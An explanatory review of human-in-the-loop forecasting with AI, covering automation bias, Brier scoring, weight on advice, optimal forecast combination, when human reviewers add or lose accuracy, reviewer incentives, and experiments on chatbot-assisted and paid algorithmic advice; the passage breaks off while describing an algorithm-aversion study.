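# Human judgement in AI-assisted expert forecasting: where automation helps and where it weakens reasoning

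## How experts and AI share a forecast, and how the result is scored

In human-in-the-loop forecasting, an AI system produces a forecast or an analysis, and a person can accept, change or reject it before anyone uses it. Retail demand planners and weather forecasters work this way, as do some analysts who put probabilities on elections, wars and interest rates. The system forecast is the number the person starts from, whether it comes from a simple statistical formula or a large language model. A judgemental forecast is one that a person reaches by weighing evidence rather than by a formula alone.

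Organisations keep a person in the process mainly for accuracy, because the expert may know something the system does not, and for accountability. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, point out that the law can hold an expert responsible but not an algorithm, and that the European AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. Accountability would justify having a person sign off on the forecast even if they made it slightly worse. The accuracy argument is weaker now that AI systems roughly match top human forecasters on several measures.

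### Four ways to divide the work

Suppose an economist has to state the probability that a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting.

The AI can act as an adviser. The economist arrives at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 70%, and then settles on a final figure. Berger and colleagues describe this as the most common way to deploy predictive AI alongside experts. Often the economist sees the 70% before forming a view, so nobody can know what the unaided forecast would have been.

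In many companies the system forecast stands unless somebody changes it, and the change is called an adjustment. For example, an economist might see 70% in the bank's model and raise it to 80% because of a speech the night before that the model has not taken in. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how businesses start with a statistical baseline and revise it for holidays, promotions and disruptions that past sales figures do not reveal. Their own system has an AI agent make the revisions. On one Chinese air route over the 2026 Spring Festival, the agent cut the baseline's average error during the holiday by 88%. The baseline was easy to improve because it came from a general-purpose forecasting model that the team had not tuned and that projected ordinary sales levels through the holiday. One route and one festival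 are also weak evidence about forecasting in general. Still, the agent supplied knowledge of the calendar in this case, and that knowledge is a standard reason for letting planners adjust forecasts.

In a third approach, the economist and the AI each write down a probability without seeing the other's, and a rule fixed in advance combines them. For example, a simple average of 40% and 70% gives 55%. Yes-or-no judgements need a different kind of rule. Berger and colleagues studied one in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree.

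When an expert and an AI disagree, someone has to decide how much weight each forecast gets. Grove and Meehl (1996) made a similar point in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, replying to professionals who said that they used both judgement and formulas, so the two did not compete. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant. Forecasts of 40% and 70% can be combined into a figure in between, but choosing that figure still means deciding how much to trust each source. An economist with an AI adviser makes that decision on every question, whereas the designer of a combining rule makes it once.

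Finally, the AI can collect inflation figures, officials' speeches and market prices, and leave the economist to estimate the probability. The economist then has no AI forecast to follow or resist, but depends on what the AI found. If its summary leaves out a dissenting vote at the last meeting, the economist may never learn of it.

### An old worry

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' predictions with a formula's, on matters such as college grades, reoffending and recovery from psychosis. The formula did about as well or better in all but one of the 16 to 20 studies, according to a passage from the book quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Many of the formulas were crude. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl counted 136 studies, of which 64 favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured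 the clinician, even though the clinician had more information in most of them.

The worry also comes from engineering. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that industrial plants installed computers because the computers controlled the process better than operators could, then asked the operators to check the computers and take over in an emergency, with skills that fade without use. Bainbridge called the checking "an impossible task". Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting it, commonly after false alarms. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied the problem in simulated flight, with airline pilots who could follow automated cues instead of looking for themselves.

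### Leaning too hard and not hard enough

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of searching and checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, as when the economist accepts 70% even though the AI has misread the date of a speech and the transcript is on the desk. An error of omission is missing something, such as the dissenting vote, because the system did not flag it.

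Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates that measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. The students sat at a computer, kept a moving target centred with a joystick, and responded to events on a set of gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It announced 94 of every 100 events, and 94% of its instructions were correct. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges could not. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid gave wrong instructions on six other events, and students followed them an average of 3.92 times, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

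Excessive trust in the aid is a poor explanation for why the students followed it, because they underrated it, guessing that it was right only about 81% of the time. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The gain on events the aid handled well outweighed the new mistakes it caused.

Overreliance is the wider term for accepting wrong AI advice, or giving advice more weight than its accuracy warrants, whatever the cause. Underreliance means rejecting advice that is right, or giving it too little weight. Researchers call underreliance algorithm aversion when it comes from distrust of machines.

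Underreliance on AI can cause more errors than overreliance, though overreliance attracts more concern. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin lesions to predicting rearrests. The AI systems were right 77% of the time. In 21% of cases, the AI disagreed with a person and was correct, but the person switched to its answer only 34% of the time. In another 13%, the AI disagreed with a person who was correct, and the person kept their answer 80% of the time. People therefore rejected correct AI advice in about 14 of every 100 cases and gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in fewer than 3.

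Skitka's students, by contrast, leaned towards the aid, probably because they were busy with a joystick and used the aid to decide when to look at the gauges. Someone who already holds an opinion on a case has a view to defend. A forecaster can be in either position, depending on whether they see the AI's number before or after thinking about the question.

### Scoring a probability

Researchers need a measure of accuracy to judge whether someone relied too much or too little on AI. For probability forecasts, they usually use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a forecaster gives a rate cut a 70% chance and the central bank cuts rates, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the bank holds rates, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A forecaster's Brier score is the average over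 many questions, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Suppose the economist starts at 40%, sees the AI's 70% and finishes at 61%:

| Forecast of a cut | Score if the bank cuts | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Economist's first estimate, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| AI advice, 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Economist's final estimate, 61% | 0.15 | 0.37 |

An expert who follows an AI's forecast of an interest rate cut will look wise or foolish depending on whether the cut happens. But a single outcome is weak evidence of the expert's judgement, because events given a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. Distinguishing good forecasting from luck requires results from many questions.

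Because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who states q for an event whose true chance is p has an expected score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero when the forecaster states the true chance, so exaggerating or hedging doesn't improve the average score. For events that happen 70% of the time, always forecasting 70% averages 0.21, while an overconfident 90% averages a worse 0.25, the same as always forecasting 50%. The second term depends only on the question. A score of 0.15 on easy questions may therefore reflect less skill than 0.20 on hard ones, so a fair comparison of people and machines has to use the same questions for both.

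### How far advice moves a person

Accuracy alone doesn't show how much the AI influenced the answer, so experimenters also calculate the weight on advice. This is the change from the first estimate to the final one, divided by the gap between the first estimate and the advice. The economist started at 40%, received advice of 70%, and ended at 61%, so the weight is 21/30 = 0.7. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully.

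The measure requires a first estimate made before the advice appears, so it cannot be used when a planner sees the system forecast from the start. It is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. Averages can mislead too, because a group mean of 0.5 could come from people who all moved halfway towards the advice, or from a group in which half copied the machine and half ignored it.

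Whether a high weight on the AI's forecast is an error depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the expert. *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (2015) explains that when the two parties are equally competent, their estimates should be averaged, which means a weight of 0.5. If the adviser is more accurate, the right weight is higher. An economist who gives a weight of 0.7 to an AI with a much better record might be underrelying on it, but giving 0.7 to an AI with a worse record than the economist's would be overreliance. People commonly give human advisers too little weight. The participants in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) tended to put more weight on their own opinion than on the adviser's.

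A well-chosen average weight on the AI's advice does not by itself show that the person adds anything. A person who moves 0.7 of the way toward the AI's forecast on every question, whether the advice is good or bad, is applying a fixed formula that a computer could apply more easily. The person's role would be justified if they moved further when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

### Three comparisons

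Studies of experts and AI often seem to contradict each other because they compare different things. Suppose that, on the same questions, an economist has a Brier score of 0.20 alone and 0.17 with an AI's advice, while the AI alone scores 0.15. Lower scores are better, so the economist with advice does better than the economist alone but worse than the AI alone, and a study's conclusion depends on which comparison it makes.

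Comparing people who have AI with people who don't shows whether access to the AI helps them. Here it helps by 0.03. This is the natural test for an economist deciding whether to use the tool. It is also easy to pass, because people will improve if they merely move their forecasts closer to those of a stronger forecaster.

Comparing the joint forecast of the person and AI with the AI's forecast alone shows whether the person adds anything, and here the economist makes the forecast worse by 0.02. Companies that track such changes call a human step's effect on the accuracy of the system forecast its "forecast value added", which is negative here. The pair would achieve complementarity only if it scored better than either does alone, which here means below 0.15. When the expert is more accurate than the AI, the pair has to beat the expert's unaided score.

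A single study can show both that an aid improves experts' forecasts and that the experts still do worse than the aid alone. In a study by Melton, included in Pollock's extracts from Meehl, fourteen counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 college students. Their predictions were compared with those of an equation that used school rank and an aptitude test. Weak predictors who were allowed to use the equation's table did as well as the good ones. Yet counsellors who knew the equation's prediction tended to do worse than the equation, a difference of borderline statistical significance. A college that checked only whether its counsellors improved would have kept them in charge of the forecast, even though comparing them with the equation would have given it reason to use the equation's predictions unchanged.

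Deskilling is the loss of ability to do a task unaided after a period of relying on automation. Measuring it requires testing the same people without the AI, both before they start using it and again afterwards. Ideally, a similar group that never had the AI answers the same questions, in case the later ones are harder. Scores achieved with the AI don't measure deskilling, because an economist who defers more and more to a strong system may get better results every year while losing the ability to produce a sound forecast alone. The loss would show only when the system failed or when somebody had to judge whether its answer made sense.

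Even a careful before-and-after study leaves out people who learned the job with the AI already in place, because they have no earlier unaided work to compare. Bainbridge saw the same problem in the automated plants of the early 1980s, which relied on former manual operators to monitor them. Later generations of operators would have had no chance to acquire the same skills.

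## When theory says a person adds accuracy

A person who is less accurate than an AI can still improve its forecasts if their mistakes differ enough from the AI's. When someone combines the two numerical forecasts, the gain depends on how strongly the person's errors are correlated with the AI's. When the person accepts or reverses the AI's yes-or-no answers, the gain is the number of errors they correct minus the number they introduce.

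### Combining two forecasts

Suppose a planner and an AI system each forecast a product's weekly sales. Both forecasts are unbiased, so neither is too high or too low on average. The spread (standard deviation) of the errors is h = 10 units for the planner and m = 8 units for the AI system, so the AI system is more accurate. The correlation between their errors, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

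The company puts a weight w on the planner's forecast and 1 − w on the machine's. The combined error is w times the planner's error plus 1 − w times the machine's, and its average square is

w²h² + (1 − w)²m² + 2w(1 − w)rhm.

The last term grows with the correlation, because shared errors add up where unrelated ones partly cancel. Setting the slope of the expression to zero gives the weight that makes it smallest:

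w = (m² − rhm) / (h² + m² − 2rhm).

*Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) credits this result to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. With r = 0.5, the best weight on the planner is (64 − 40)/(100 + 64 − 80), or 0.29. The combined forecast then has an error spread of 7.56, about 5% below the machine's 8, even though the planner's errors are a quarter larger than the machine's.

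The numerator is positive only when r is below m/h, which is 0.8 here. When r equals 0.8, the planner adds no accuracy.

| Error correlation | Best weight on the planner | Error spread at the best weight | Error spread of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 6.25 | 6.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 7.56 | 7.81 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 8.00 | 8.54 |
| 0.9 | −0.40 | 7.80 | 8.77 |

A company that simply averages the two forecasts does worse than the machine alone once the correlation between their errors passes about 0.58. The limit also falls as machines improve. If the machine's error spread fell from 8 to 5 and the planner's stayed at 10, the planner would help only at correlations below 0.5.

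The negative weight in the last row makes sense. When two forecasters share most of their errors and the planner's are larger, the gap between their forecasts is a clue to the direction of the shared error. If the planner forecasts 120 and the machine 110, the best combined forecast is 106. Few companies would dare to use such a weight, and doing so safely would require a very good estimate of the correlation.

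Reading the AI's answer first can raise the correlation between a planner's error and the machine's. Suppose the machine's error has a spread of 8, and a planner adjusts its number on hunches unrelated to sales, adding random error with a spread of 6. The planner's total error spread is √(8² + 6²) = 10, and its correlation with the machine's error is 8/10 = 0.8. This planner is as accurate as the one who worked alone, but the best weight on their forecast is now zero. Radchenko and colleagues give the general rule that a forecast that is just another forecast plus noise should get no weight.

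A planner who has seen the machine's number can still add accuracy by contributing real knowledge, such as a promotion the machine missed. But seeing the number may stop the planner from looking for that knowledge, which is partly why Berger and colleagues recommend collecting human and AI judgements separately. Replacing the planner with a second AI may not help much, because different models can make similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

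### Private information and shared evidence

Forecasters make different errors largely because they know different things. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, model a radiologist who sees the same X-ray as an AI but also knows the patient's history. Private information like the history is a good reason to involve an expert even when the AI is more accurate overall, but the shared X-ray makes the expert's job difficult.

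The same difficulty arises for an economist forecasting an interest rate cut. Say the economist starts at even odds. A published inflation report raises the odds to 4 to 1 in favour of a cut, or 80%. Several employers have told the economist privately that wages are rising fast, which halves the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. The AI was given the inflation report but not the employers' comments, and it forecasts 80%.

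The economist has already counted all the evidence behind the AI's forecast, so the right answer is still 67%. But an economist who treats the 80% as new evidence will multiply the odds by four a second time and get 8 to 1, or 89%. If 67% is the true chance, that mistake adds about 0.05 to the expected Brier score, while copying the AI's 80% would have added only about 0.02. The economist had better information than the AI but would have been more accurate without seeing its forecast.

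In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, a person's final log odds equal b times the evidence in the AI's forecast plus d times the log odds implied by the person's own information. A perfect reasoner sets both b and d to 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that their own information does not already cover. A person whose b is smaller than d gives the AI too little weight relative to their own information, which Agarwal and colleagues call "automation neglect". Treating the two sources as independent when they overlap is "signal dependence neglect", the double counting in the economist's case.

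Giving the AI too little weight wastes some of its value, but in the model AI help still improves decisions on average, because the person moves in the right direction, just not far enough. Double counting can make AI help harmful because it can push a person past the right answer, as it did the economist. The radiologists in the paper's experiment appeared to make both mistakes.

This complicates the usual advice to trust a good AI more. An economist who moved further towards the 80% would be correcting an underreliance that did not exist. To decide how far to move, the economist needs to know what information the AI had, and cannot learn this from a probability alone.

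### Reviewing yes-or-no answers

A reviewer who receives a yes-or-no output, such as a prediction that a bill will pass, can only accept it or reverse it. Call the AI's accuracy a. The reviewer wrongly overrules a share u of its right answers and catches a share c of its wrong ones. The final accuracy is

a(1 − u) + (1 − a)c.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of an AI's errors and wrongly overrules 5% of its right answers. If the AI is 70% accurate, then in 1,000 outputs the reviewer corrects 120 of the 300 errors and overrules 35 of the 700 right answers, so accuracy rises to 78.5%. If the AI is 90% accurate, the same reviewer corrects 40 of the 100 errors but overrules 45 of the 900 right answers, so accuracy falls to 89.5%.

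The reviewer breaks even when a = c/(c + u), which is 88.9% here. The reviewer is the same in both cases, but the better AI makes fewer errors to fix and gives more right answers to spoil. If the AI is 99% accurate, a reviewer who still catches 40% of errors adds accuracy only if they wrongly overrule fewer than about one right answer in 250.

Upgrading the AI is still worthwhile in this example, since final accuracy rises from 78.5% to 89.5%, but this 11-point gain is smaller than the AI's own 20-point improvement. A company that keeps its old review process after an upgrade may never notice the shortfall, because the reviewed results will look better than last year's.

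The pooled results of Berger and colleagues give a rough idea of realistic values. Their rates of accepted and rejected advice imply that people caught about 45% of the AI's errors and overruled about 18% of its right answers. Such a reviewer would neither raise nor lower accuracy if the AI were about 72% accurate, a little below the 77% average of the AI systems they pooled. The rates combine very different tasks, so they are a poor guide to any one of them.

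Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, show the reversal with named AI models. They recruited people online to judge statements true or false while seeing probabilities from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time of the experiment in mid-2024. They then used the participants' measured behaviour to predict how people would do with other models. Human review would raise GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.3% to 74.1%, but would lower the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026 with web access, from 86.4% to 83.0%.

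Nobody in that experiment worked with the newer model, and professionals might behave differently from people recruited online. The researchers also audited 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the answer key. Sol's real accuracy is therefore probably higher than 86.4%, so a reviewer would have even fewer errors to fix.

People in the experiment stuck to their own view mainly because they overrated their own evidence. The researchers estimate that eliminating this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while eliminating distrust of the AI would add 0.1. Telling reviewers that the AI is excellent therefore does little to reduce the share of its right answers they overrule when they also overrate their own judgement.

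The break-even point also applies to groups of cases. An AI that is 90% accurate overall may be only 60% accurate on the questions where it is unsure, and a mediocre reviewer can help with those. Agarwal and colleagues predict that sending people only the 13.9% of statements on which Sol was least certain would give 86.7% accuracy, slightly above Sol alone. With GPT-4o, the best policy sent people 45.5% of statements. Human review should therefore still help with Sol in this task, but on far fewer statements than with GPT-4o and with very little gain in accuracy.

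### Why experts check less as AI improves

Experts decide how much effort to put into catching the AI's errors. Suppose a check costs $50 of an expert's time, catches 40% of the AI's errors and never makes a right answer wrong, and each uncaught error costs $2,000. When the AI is wrong 30% of the time, a check saves 0.3 × 0.4 × $2,000 = $240 on average. At a 10% error rate it saves $80, and at 1% it saves $8. An expert who weighs costs against benefits will stop checking once the error rate falls below 6.25%, because a check then saves less than the $50 it costs.

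If those figures are right, stopping is harmless. Some errors get through, but catching them would take more effort than it is worth, and the expert can use that time elsewhere. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) analyses a worker with limited time who must choose between doing each project carefully and finishing more of them. When the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always raises total output, even though the worker puts less effort into each project.

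But a better AI can lower final accuracy if the worker overrates it. If the AI's accuracy in the $50 example rises from 85% to 90% but the expert comes to believe it is 95%, the expert thinks a check saves only $40 and stops checking. Final accuracy then falls from 91%, when the expert checked everything, to the AI's own 90%. Continued checking would have raised it to 94%. Qi and Wang prove that this kind of decline can happen over some range of AI ability. A worker who underrates the AI wastes effort, but output still improves as the AI does, only more slowly. Their proof is mathematical and does not establish how often real workers overrate AI by enough to matter.

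Even an expert who knows the exact error rate may check too little when errors are rare and expensive. If a mistake would cost $500,000 and the error rate is 1%, a check saves $2,000 on average, forty times its cost. The employer wants that check, but an expert who loses only a small bonus when the forecast fails may not bother.

Paying reviewers for accuracy becomes a poor remedy as the AI improves. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) use the review formula but assume that the reviewer never wrongly overrules the AI, so review can only help. They show that if a company pays reviewers a fixed bonus for each correct result, the pay needed to sustain a given level of checking grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Reducing the error rate from 30% to 1% multiplies that minimum by 30. Better payment rules can slow this growth, but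 no rule based on accuracy alone can stop it. They propose planting known errors and paying reviewers to find them, so that the reward depends on how many errors the company plants.

Bastani and Cachon reached an earlier version of the result. According to Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a company might rationally choose a less reliable AI to keep its staff alert. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a related argument by Athey and co-authors: people have less reason to gather information when they know the AI will usually make the decision, so an organisation may do better to leave the decision with a person even when the AI predicts better. The reviewers in these pay models respond only to money and effort. Forecasters with a public record or professional pride have other reasons to check, so the models probably exaggerate the problem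 for senior experts but describe piece-rate reviewers fairly well.

Changed conditions are a separate danger. An expert learns the AI's error rate from its past forecasts, and a new tax or a change in a central bank's target can suddenly make that rate obsolete. An expert who has stopped making their own forecasts has nothing to compare the AI's with. Qi and Wang cite a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which supervisors may never find out whether the machine is better than they are, because they explore too little. Forecasters do eventually see outcomes, but they wait a long time for each one when a question resolves only once a year.

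*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. As the AI improves and errors become rarer, even motivated reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of them. Higher volume can also offset a lower error rate. If AI triples the number of items and halves the error rate, the total number of errors rises by half.

In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that showing people the AI's probability reduced their use of outside sources, their web searches and their time per statement by roughly a tenth. People cut back most where the AI was confident. Their own judgement, measured separately from the AI's advice, was only slightly less accurate overall, but it was 2.7 percentage points less accurate on statements that the AI confidently rated false. The loss of effort was therefore mostly harmless for a task that takes under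 a minute with an AI of 2024, but planners who work with a much stronger system for years have far more opportunity to stop looking for information themselves.

### Where the assumptions fail

**Biased forecasts.** The combination formula assumes that neither forecaster leans high or low, but planners often do. If the planner in the sales example overestimates by more than about 9 units on average, the bias cancels the gain from giving them a weight of 0.29. A steady bias is easy to fix if someone keeps records. *Combination of Forecasts*, a set of classroom notes, describes the standard method, which is to regress past outcomes on both forecasts and include a constant that absorbs the bias. A bias that comes and goes, for instance when a planner pads forecasts before a product launch, is much harder to remove. When the planner's and machine's forecasts are both too high, no average of the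 two can correct the error, because the right answer is below both.

Nobody knows in advance how strongly the expert's errors and the AI's errors are correlated, and estimating this takes more data than most companies have. With 30 past pairs of forecasts, a measured correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.62 to 0.90. In the sales example, the best weight on the planner would be 0.22 if the true correlation were 0.62 and −0.4 if it were 0.90. Radchenko and colleagues find that the weights are least stable when forecasts are highly correlated and similarly accurate, which is likely when a good expert's forecasts are combined with a good AI's. This instability helps explain why plain averages often beat weights that are optimal in theory, a pattern that *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces through five decades of research. Replacing the AI with a new version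 adds to the problem, because the old error record no longer describes the AI in use.

**Skill that changes with use.** Expert skill is fixed in all the formulas, but it may change with how the work is divided. *The Institutional Window* (2026) sets out a model, credited to Singh and co-authors, in which people gain skill by working through cases where the AI fails and lose skill on cases they leave to it. To maintain their skill, they must work a share γ/(φπ + γ) of cases themselves, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the skill gained from each failure and γ is the skill lost on each case left to the AI. If φ is ten times γ, that share is 25% when the AI fails 30% of the time, 50% when it fails 10% of the time, and 91% when it fails 1% of the time.

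The ten-to-one ratio is only an illustration, and the required share rises this steeply only if people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. If they also learn from checking correct answers, the share rises more slowly, though it still rises unless they learn as much from a correct answer as from a failure. An employer who cuts checking because each check no longer pays for itself may therefore save money now but lose the skilled reviewer it would need when conditions change.

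## Experiments in which people forecast with AI advice

In an experiment, researchers control who sees an AI's forecast and when, so they can measure how far people move towards it and whether they move further when it is right. The results look contradictory at first. In some experiments people stop using a machine that forecasts better than they do, and in others they pay for a machine's advice and gain nothing from it.

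### A chatbot trial from 2023

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested whether a chatbot makes ordinary people better forecasters. In November 2023 they asked 991 people from an online research platform to forecast six numbers for the end of December, such as the closing value of a share index or the rouble's exchange rate. Participants had to send their chatbot at least one message, and any further use was optional.

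Two groups used GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. For one group, the researchers instructed the model to act as a superforecaster, a person with a record of top accuracy in scored forecasting tournaments. They told it to start from how often similar things had happened, adjust for the case at hand and state its uncertainty. For the other group, they told it to be overconfident and to neglect past frequencies. The control group used DaVinci-003, a much weaker model instructed not to forecast.

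The researchers divided each error by the spread of the control group's errors on that question, so that they could average questions with different units. They also capped extreme values to keep a few wild answers from dominating the average. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the biased one (28% lower). The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance.

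The deliberately biased assistant therefore seemed to help as much as the superforecasting one, but much of that result came from a single question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power. Some participants may have given Bitcoin's price in dollars instead, which is a far smaller number. The median answer among users of the biased assistant was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, and much closer to the truth. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers removed the question after seeing the data, so a new trial is needed to confirm the superforecasting assistant's advantage.

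The researchers also asked the two assistants each question directly. The table compares the assistants' errors with the average errors of the people who used them. The assistants' errors are given as a percentage of the true value, and the people's errors are in units of the control group's spread.

| Question | Superforecasting assistant alone | Biased assistant alone | Control group | Users of superforecasting assistant | Users of biased assistant |
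|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport share index | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrant arrivals by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The superforecasting assistant's forecasts were closer to the truth on all six questions, but its users' forecasts were closer on only three. On migrant arrivals, the biased assistant's figure was nearly six times too high, but its users did about as well as the control group, so most of them can't have copied it. On the hash rate, the superforecasting assistant's figure was about half the true value, which is good compared with a guess thousands of times too low, but its users did no better than the control group. Many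 of them evidently never asked for its figure or didn't use it.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing a forecast with a capable model made people think harder, whatever numbers it gave. But the numbers themselves could also explain the result. Few people know how many commercial flights operate in a day, so any figure of roughly the right size would keep them from guessing wildly. The trial can't separate the two explanations, because the control chatbot gave no figures and was also worse at conversation.

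### Skill, crowds and hard questions

In several other kinds of work, AI help has benefited weaker performers most, but in the trial the gain was almost identical for the more and less skilled halves of the sample. This is weak evidence, however, because the measure of skill barely predicted accuracy. The researchers judged skill from three short probability questions and from how well people guessed the average answer. The "skilled" half did only slightly better on the six main questions, by a margin that could be chance.

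The median of a crowd's independent forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, but it may lose that advantage if everyone consults the same AI and shares its errors. Across all six questions, the crowd's error was 0.55 in the control group, 0.52 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.41 with the biased one. Without the hash-rate question, the errors were 0.15, 0.11 and 0.28 respectively.

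On the remaining five questions, the biased assistant made individuals better on average while nearly doubling the error of the crowd. This can happen if the assistant stops people from making wild guesses but pulls them all in the same wrong direction. Wild guesses have little effect on the crowd's median, so removing them barely helps it, while the shared bias makes it worse. Schoenegger and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about crowds, because including or excluding one question reverses the result. An organisation that averages its analysts' forecasts still has reason to worry about giving them all the same assistant.

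The test of question difficulty is even less informative. Participants rated migrant arrivals and the hash rate as the hardest questions, and neither assistant's effect differed significantly between hard and easy ones. When the researchers dropped the hash rate, the biased assistant helped significantly less on hard questions, but that left only migrant arrivals, the question on which that assistant was least accurate.

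### What the trial leaves open

The trial compared people who had a strong chatbot with a control group who had a weak one. Nobody forecast unaided, so doing better than the control group is not quite the same as doing better than people working alone. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that using a chatbot could in principle make people forecast worse than using none, though they think this unlikely. The trial also had no AI-alone group, and the chatbots' direct answers can't substitute for one because their published errors are in different units from the users' scores. The results therefore don't show whether participants improved on the AI's forecasts or made them worse.

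Few of the participants, if any, were experts, and the AI was poor by present standards. GPT-4 Turbo had no internet access, and its training data stopped in April 2023, seven months before the trial. In an earlier tournament that Schoenegger and colleagues cite, the original GPT-4 was significantly less accurate than the median of a human crowd and not detectably better than random guessing. Current systems roughly match top human forecasters, so they should help an ordinary person more than GPT-4 Turbo did.

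A person would not necessarily improve the AI's forecasts. The researchers compare forecasting with chess, where a human partner made a difference for about a decade, until computers became much stronger than people around 2004. Testing whether experts improve an AI's forecasts would require skilled forecasters, a current AI, and a score for the AI alone on the same questions.

### Paying for stock forecasts

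For *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments at the University of Osaka on how much people value advice, as shown by what they will pay for it. In the first, between October 2023 and June 2024, 311 students looked at 12-month price charts of unnamed American shares and forecast each price 30 days later. Each forecast earned 20 points minus one for each percentage point of error.

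After forecasting ten charts, the students could buy advice and forecast the same charts again. One group could buy forecasts from a machine-learning model trained on the price histories of 83 companies, a second could buy the average forecast of 198 certified financial analysts, and a third could buy the average forecast of 233 students. Each participant stated the most they would pay, from 0 to 10 points, and the computer then drew a random price for each chart. Anyone whose limit was at or above the price bought the advice at that price. Participants had no reason to understate their limit, because a lower limit could not reduce the price they paid.

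On average, participants offered 4.97 points for the algorithm's advice, 4.21 for the analysts' and 3.02 for the students'. Those who bought advice gave it a weight of about 0.8 if it came from the algorithm or the analysts, and 0.57 if it came from the students.

The algorithm's forecasts were less accurate than the analysts' or the students'. Its buyers improved by 0.07 points per chart, less than the 0.50 points the same group gained on charts where they tried again without advice. Buyers of the analysts' forecasts improved by 0.94 points and buyers of the students' forecasts by 1.21. All three groups lost money after paying for the advice, and the algorithm's buyers lost the most, at 3.08 points per purchase. The researchers calculated that, to avoid losing on average, buyers could have offered at most 1.9 points for the analysts' forecasts, 1.1 for the students' and nothing for the algorithm's.

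The task exaggerates the students' apparent overreliance. Next month's share price is almost impossible to predict from a chart, so no adviser could have been worth much. The students were also spending points the researchers had given them, and curiosity may have raised their offers.

The second experiment, with 201 participants in February 2026, addressed both problems. Participants first earned their points by doing a tedious task on screen. After each of 20 rounds, they saw how accurate the advice had been and what they would have gained by following it, whether or not they had bought it. Opening offers were lower, at 3.0 points for the algorithm and 3.8 for the analysts among participants who read a full description of their adviser. Offers fell gradually over the rounds, but participants still paid more than the advice was worth. By the second half, their own first forecasts had improved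 by about two points, so the advice could add less. Offers for the algorithm responded to whether its past advice had improved accuracy, but offers did not respond to whether the advice had repaid its price for either adviser.

The weights also changed, with buyers now giving the algorithm about 0.6 and the analysts between 0.7 and 0.8. By then, participants had seen both advisers make mistakes, which in older experiments was enough to turn people against an algorithm.

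### Abandoning a machine, and preferring one

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well business students had done on their course, or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. They first randomly assigned participants to watch a statistical model forecast and see the right answers, to practise forecasting themselves, to do both, or to do neither. Each participant then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus in a final round. In one version, the choice was between the model's forecasts and another participant's.

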